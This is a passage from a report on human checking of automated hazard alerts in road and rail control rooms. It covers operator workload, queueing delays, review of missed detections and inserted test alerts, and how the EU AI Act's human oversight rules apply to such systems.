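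The limit for upsets has some support from research. Operators in training simulators took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm, which allows about one alarm a minute if people should be busy no more than 80% of the time. The limit for normal operation followed a British survey that found plants averaged about five alarms per ten minutes, but that figure doesn't show how many alarms operators could handle safely.

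Reising and Montgomery compared the limits with data from 37 operator consoles. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, but only two came close to the limit for upsets. Well-run consoles were probably over-represented in the sample. Participating companies complained that the limits were not adjusted for a plant's size, complexity or level of automation.

The next table applies the limits for normal operation to alert rates from the earlier cases.

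| System | Alerts per ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| M25 radar trial | 0.4 | Very likely acceptable |
| Willesden Green cameras | 0.4 | Very likely acceptable |
| San Antonio traffic alarms | 1.8 | Manageable |
| Washington Metro track circuits, per console | 2.6 | Possibly over-demanding |
| Norfolk Southern detector desk | 4.2 | Possibly over-demanding |
| West Midlands radar, busier day in July 2023 | 5.3 | Likely over-demanding |
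| Cannes cameras, film festival | 19.9 | Very likely unacceptable |

The comparison is rough because the limits apply to all the alarms one operator receives, while several of these control rooms had more than one operator and also received other alarms. It is still enough to identify the overload in Cannes. But a low average rate does not guarantee a response. The M25 trial had one of the lowest rates, yet almost half of its alerts cleared before anyone investigated them.

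A plant alarm also differs from most transport alerts. IChemE defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. That definition would exclude alerts triggered by cleaning buckets at SNCF and by most of the people on benches at Willesden Green. Even if a control room received fewer than one alert every ten minutes, nearly all of them could be false. Wilde Analysis describes much of EEMUA 191 as generic and says that trainers have used it in the rail sector, but that does not show that its numerical limits suit a railway.

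Cutting alarms to reach a limit can also deprive operators of information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what is happening. A road or rail company could use the industrial limits to judge the combined workload from all the systems on an operator's desk. It would also need to set a minimum detection rate for each detector, because raising the thresholds is an easy way to reduce alarms but can make the system miss more hazards.

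## What human checking of alerts requires

Limits on alarms per ten minutes, like those in chemical plants, protect operators from overload but do not make their checks effective. A check adds safety only if the operator:

- has time to act before the harm occurs
- can see the scene independently of the detector
- has the authority to respond
- learns whether earlier decisions were right
- has few enough alerts to pay attention to each one

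Any of these can be missing even though the written procedure leaves the decision to a person.

### Time, evidence, authority and feedback

The East Palestine crew had about a minute's warning and Washington's controllers had at most 48 seconds, which was too little time for anyone to check an alert and then radio a driver. On a motorway, a car at 70 mph covers almost 1.6 km during a 50-second check, so a checked alert can protect only drivers who were farther than that from the hazard when the check began.

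An M25 operator can check a radar alert on camera and see when the radar is wrong. Washington's controllers had only the track display, which used data from the same faulty circuit as the alarms, so a second controller at that screen would not have helped. Similarly, two people checking the same blurred image may not do much better than one. If each misses 20% of hazards for unrelated reasons, together they will miss only 4%, but if the blur causes every miss, they will still miss 20%.

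Authority can be missing in practice even when someone is officially responsible. Norfolk Southern's single analyst received the Salem alert, but no rule required him to have the train stopped. Management priorities can also discourage people from using the authority they have. The Washington Metro gave priority to keeping trains moving, so a controller who held trains for every doubtful alarm would soon have had to justify the delays.

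Operators tend to hear about it when they send a team to a false alarm, but they may never find out that they dismissed a real hazard. RATP's screening team dismissed 2,071 of its 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. A second person could have rechecked a tenth of these dismissed alerts in about nine minutes a day, at 50 seconds each. But even if that sample had contained no mistakes, the team could still have wrongly dismissed about 35 alerts, more than the 14 it passed on. Rechecking all 2,071 would have taken about 29 hours over the 20 days, which seems manageable for a new system.

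### How much of an operator's time alerts take

The basic workload calculation is:

share of staff time = alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ (3,600 × number of operators)

An operator who receives 60 alerts an hour and takes 50 seconds to check each one spends 83% of the time on alerts, before doing any other task. Workload depends as much on handling time as on the number of alerts. Norfolk Southern's analyst received about 25 alerts an hour, which would take up 35% of his time at 50 seconds each but 83% at two minutes each.

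During the Cannes film festival, the software raised about 119 alarms an hour for one police officer to check. Checking them all at 50 seconds each would have required 1.7 officers. The officers processed 69% of the alarms, so even without breaks they spent at most 44 seconds on each on average. Shorter checks make a workload look manageable in the records, but operators may be looking less carefully.

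An operator can have spare time on average and still keep urgent alerts waiting. If alerts arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, queueing theory gives the average wait before a single operator opens one:

average wait = handling time × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up. The following figures assume 50 seconds per alert and no other tasks.

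| Alerts per hour | Share of operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 42% | 18 seconds |
| 45 | 63% | 42 seconds |
| 60 | 83% | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| 70 | 97% | 14 minutes 35 seconds |

At 60 alerts an hour, the average wait alone is longer than the 90 seconds that National Highways allows for classifying an alert.

In practice, alerts often come in bursts, so operators take longer to reach them. Twenty alerts an hour take up only 28% of an operator's time, but if all 20 arrive in the same minute, the operator will not open the last one for about 16 minutes. A burst of 200, like those that "mirroring" could cause on English motorways, would take nearly three hours to clear. Heavy rain can cause both false alarms and crashes, so a real hazard may well arrive in the middle of a burst. Control rooms need to plan for their busiest ten minutes as well as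 for the average day.

The number of alerts also grows with the number of cameras. At the Olympic rate of about 104 alerts a day from 300 cameras, running the software on all of RATP's 14,000 cameras would produce almost 4,900 alerts a day, enough to occupy nearly three people around the clock. The figure could be lower, because RATP chose 300 cameras in places where it expected the software to be useful.

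If the number of cameras doubles and staffing stays the same, an operator who had 30 alerts an hour will have 60, and the average wait will rise sevenfold. To prevent this, the company has to halve the number of alerts per camera. Raising the alert threshold would do that, but the system would also miss more hazards. Better models, better camera positions and grouping of repeated alerts could reduce the number of alerts with a smaller increase in missed hazards.

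### Finding what the detector misses

Reviewing footage that produced no alert can reveal the detector's misses, but it takes a lot of time. On the M25, reviewers found only one missed vehicle for every 17 hours of video, even though stopped vehicles are fairly common. In the earlier example of 1,000 cameras, the detector misses two hazards a day in 24,000 hours of footage, so a reviewer watching randomly chosen footage would need about 12,000 hours to find one.

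A better method for rare hazards is to review moments that scored just below the threshold. In the same example, the lowest threshold would add about 1,300 alerts a day, which would include, on average, 1.4 of the two hazards missed each day. Reviewing a tenth of these alerts would take less than two hours a day and find a missed hazard about once a week. For a fixed rule, staff could run a looser version in the background and review the extra alarms without sending them to the control room. For example, they could run a 35 mph limit alongside San Antonio's 25 mph one.

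This method will miss hazards that received very low scores, such as a person almost hidden behind a pillar, so some random review is still necessary. The rare-target effect also applies to reviewers, who will probably overlook some hazards in hours of uneventful video. This would make the detector seem better than it is.

Staged events are useful because the organisers know what the detector should have found. If the operators don't know about the test, it also measures their response. But each event takes staff time, and tests on the track may have to wait until the railway is closed. A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the software detects all 30 staged falls, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 88%.

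Test conditions matter too. The faulty Washington circuit passed a test near one end but failed one in the middle. Similarly, staging a fall on an empty, well-lit platform does not show whether the software would detect a fall in a crowd.

### Test images in the operator's queue

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting an artificial image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software then shows the screener whether they found it. A control room could similarly mix recorded or artificial clips of hazards with its real alerts to measure how often the operator misses a hazard. To test the detector as well, staff would have to insert the clips into the video before the detector analyses it.

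In the 1,000-camera example, adding 18 test alerts a day would raise the share of alerts that show a hazard from 11% to 20%. Checking them would take 15 minutes a day. In less than six days, the control room would have 100 results, enough to measure its overall response rate to within about ten percentage points. At the lowest threshold, where only 1.3% of alerts are true, the same 18 tests would raise the share to 2.5%.

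The experiments on rare targets suggest that seeing more hazards would make operators more willing to report them. The effect may be small, because people in the Sandia letter search were biased towards answering "no target" even when half the trials had one. None of the six transport cases included a measurement of whether inserted tests improved operators' responses.

Inserted tests also carry risks. Operators may learn to recognise the artificial clips, in which case good test results are weak evidence of how well they identify real hazards. They may also mistake a real person on the track for a test. The software should therefore tell the operator that a clip was a test as soon as they have made a decision, before anyone sends a team, and should not insert tests during a real incident.

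### Which responses can be automatic

Waiting for a person to confirm an alert delays the response to a real hazard but prevents a needless response to a false one. If p is the probability that the alert is true, an automatic response is worthwhile when

p × benefit of responding sooner > (1 − p) × cost of a needless response

At 11% precision, an automatic response is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding sooner is at least about eight times the harm of a needless response. At 94%, roughly what National Highways reported for its radar in 2023 and 2024, it is worthwhile even if the harm is up to about 15 times the benefit. A response that does little harm and can be reversed therefore needs much less certainty. The table gives a reasonable division of some common responses into those that can be automatic and those a person should check first.

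| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Automatic or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Show a warning message to drivers | Small, unless frequent errors teach drivers to ignore the signs | Automatic |
| Hold a train at a platform | A short delay | Automatic if precision is fairly high |
| Close a motorway lane | Sudden lane changes and queues | Confirmed |
| Stop a train between stations | Longer delays and possibly stranded passengers | Confirmed, unless a few seconds could save a life |
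| Change tunnel ventilation | Possibly smoke blown towards people | Confirmed, using a prepared plan |

England's automatic warning signs follow this approach, with an operator confirming the alert before closing the lane.

Companies also have to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert. The Washington Metro's software deleted unanswered minor alarms. When a system detects a possible person on the track, holding the next train after a few seconds unless an operator cancels the hold would be safer. The operator would still be in control, but the system would respond to the hazard even during a lunch break or a burst of other alerts.

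### Whether to remove the human check

The case for more automation is reasonable where human checking adds little. None of the thousands of alarms that officers processed in Cannes required anyone to go to the scene, supervisors at Willesden Green left most safeguarding alerts unacknowledged, and SNCF had no video operators on shift for part of the night. A second model could check every alert within seconds at any hour. If operators are too busy to check alerts properly, requiring their approval adds delay and makes them responsible for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

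The Cannes figures support improving the detector more than removing the officers. Without a check, the town would have had to send patrols to thousands of false alarms or ignore every alert. A second model could have filtered out many of the false alarms, but such models can also reject real hazards, as the wildfire tests showed.

People can also use information that the cameras don't provide, such as a phone call from a driver or the knowledge that a train terminates at the station. If they stop checking alerts, they will have less practice when the automation fails. The experiments on over-reliance are another reason for caution.

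A fair test would give the same alerts to operators and to a second model, then compare how many real hazards each dismissed and how long each took. None of the six cases included this comparison. Until someone makes it, the argument for automation is strongest for responses that use few resources and for removing obvious false alarms, provided that people recheck a sample of the rejected alerts.

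### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its safety requirements on systems that it classifies as "high-risk". It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The text of the human oversight rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

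- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 covers operators' authority and understanding better than their time, workload or feedback. It sets no limit on alerts per operator and no minimum time for a check. The right to override an output is useful against false alarms but not against missed hazards, which produce no alert to override. The duty to let people watch for faults could help with misses, though Article 14 does not specifically require anyone to review footage that triggered no alert.

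Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice. Providers and deployers each control only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider can explain the system's limits and design a clear display, but the deployer decides how many alerts each operator receives. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify a staffing level.

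Regulators also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a control room had trained its staff about automation bias, but only an experiment, such as one that inserts test alerts, could show whether the staff notice when the system is wrong.

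### How the Act treats roads and railways

Only one of the six cases, the French trial, took place in the EU. The EU AI Act covers machine learning and some expert systems, but generally not simple rules that engineers set, such as San Antonio's 25 mph limit.

For roads, Annex III of the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat such a system as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity. The draft adds that regulators should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

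It is unclear whether a learned model that only alerts an operator to stopped vehicles would qualify as high-risk. The draft includes systems that detect situations which could directly lead to physical harm, and one of its examples of a high-risk system is software that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists software that warns an electricity control centre of likely outages as not high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the operator more options.

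That reasoning would exclude some road detectors from Article 14 because a person makes the final decision. Yet Article 14 describes automation bias as a particular concern for systems that inform human decisions. A detector that also switches on warning signs, as the English radar does, would be easier to classify as a safety component.

The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the EU amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, says a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A stopped-vehicle detector seems to meet that definition, which does not require a component to protect the infrastructure itself.

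Railways are not listed in Annex III of the *EU AI Act*. AI safety components in rail products can still be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws, but most of the Act does not apply directly to the part of that annex that includes rail. Article 14 therefore does not directly bind these systems. Instead, Article 106 amends the rail interoperability directive. When the Commission adopts certain further rules under the directive, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight. The directive does not cover metros.

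Station cameras may fall outside both routes if they only look for abandoned bags or people on the track. Remote identification of people by face or other biometric data is high-risk, and at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Detecting a person without identifying them does not count as remote identification. The European Commission's draft also treats inferring aggression from posture as high-risk emotion recognition, but does not treat detecting a gesture alone that way. Under that interpretation, TfL's raised-arms alert might be high-risk in the EU if its purpose was to infer aggression.

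Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk. The 2026 amendment makes clear that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

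| Type of system | Application date |
|---|---|
| Road traffic and other systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems classified as high-risk through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Whether Article 14 applies to railways still depends on future rail rules, and the 2028 date does not make it apply to them directly. Since 27 July 2026, the writers of those rules have had to consider the Act's requirements.

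Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a private motorway operator could install new units of an existing detector after December 2027 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.
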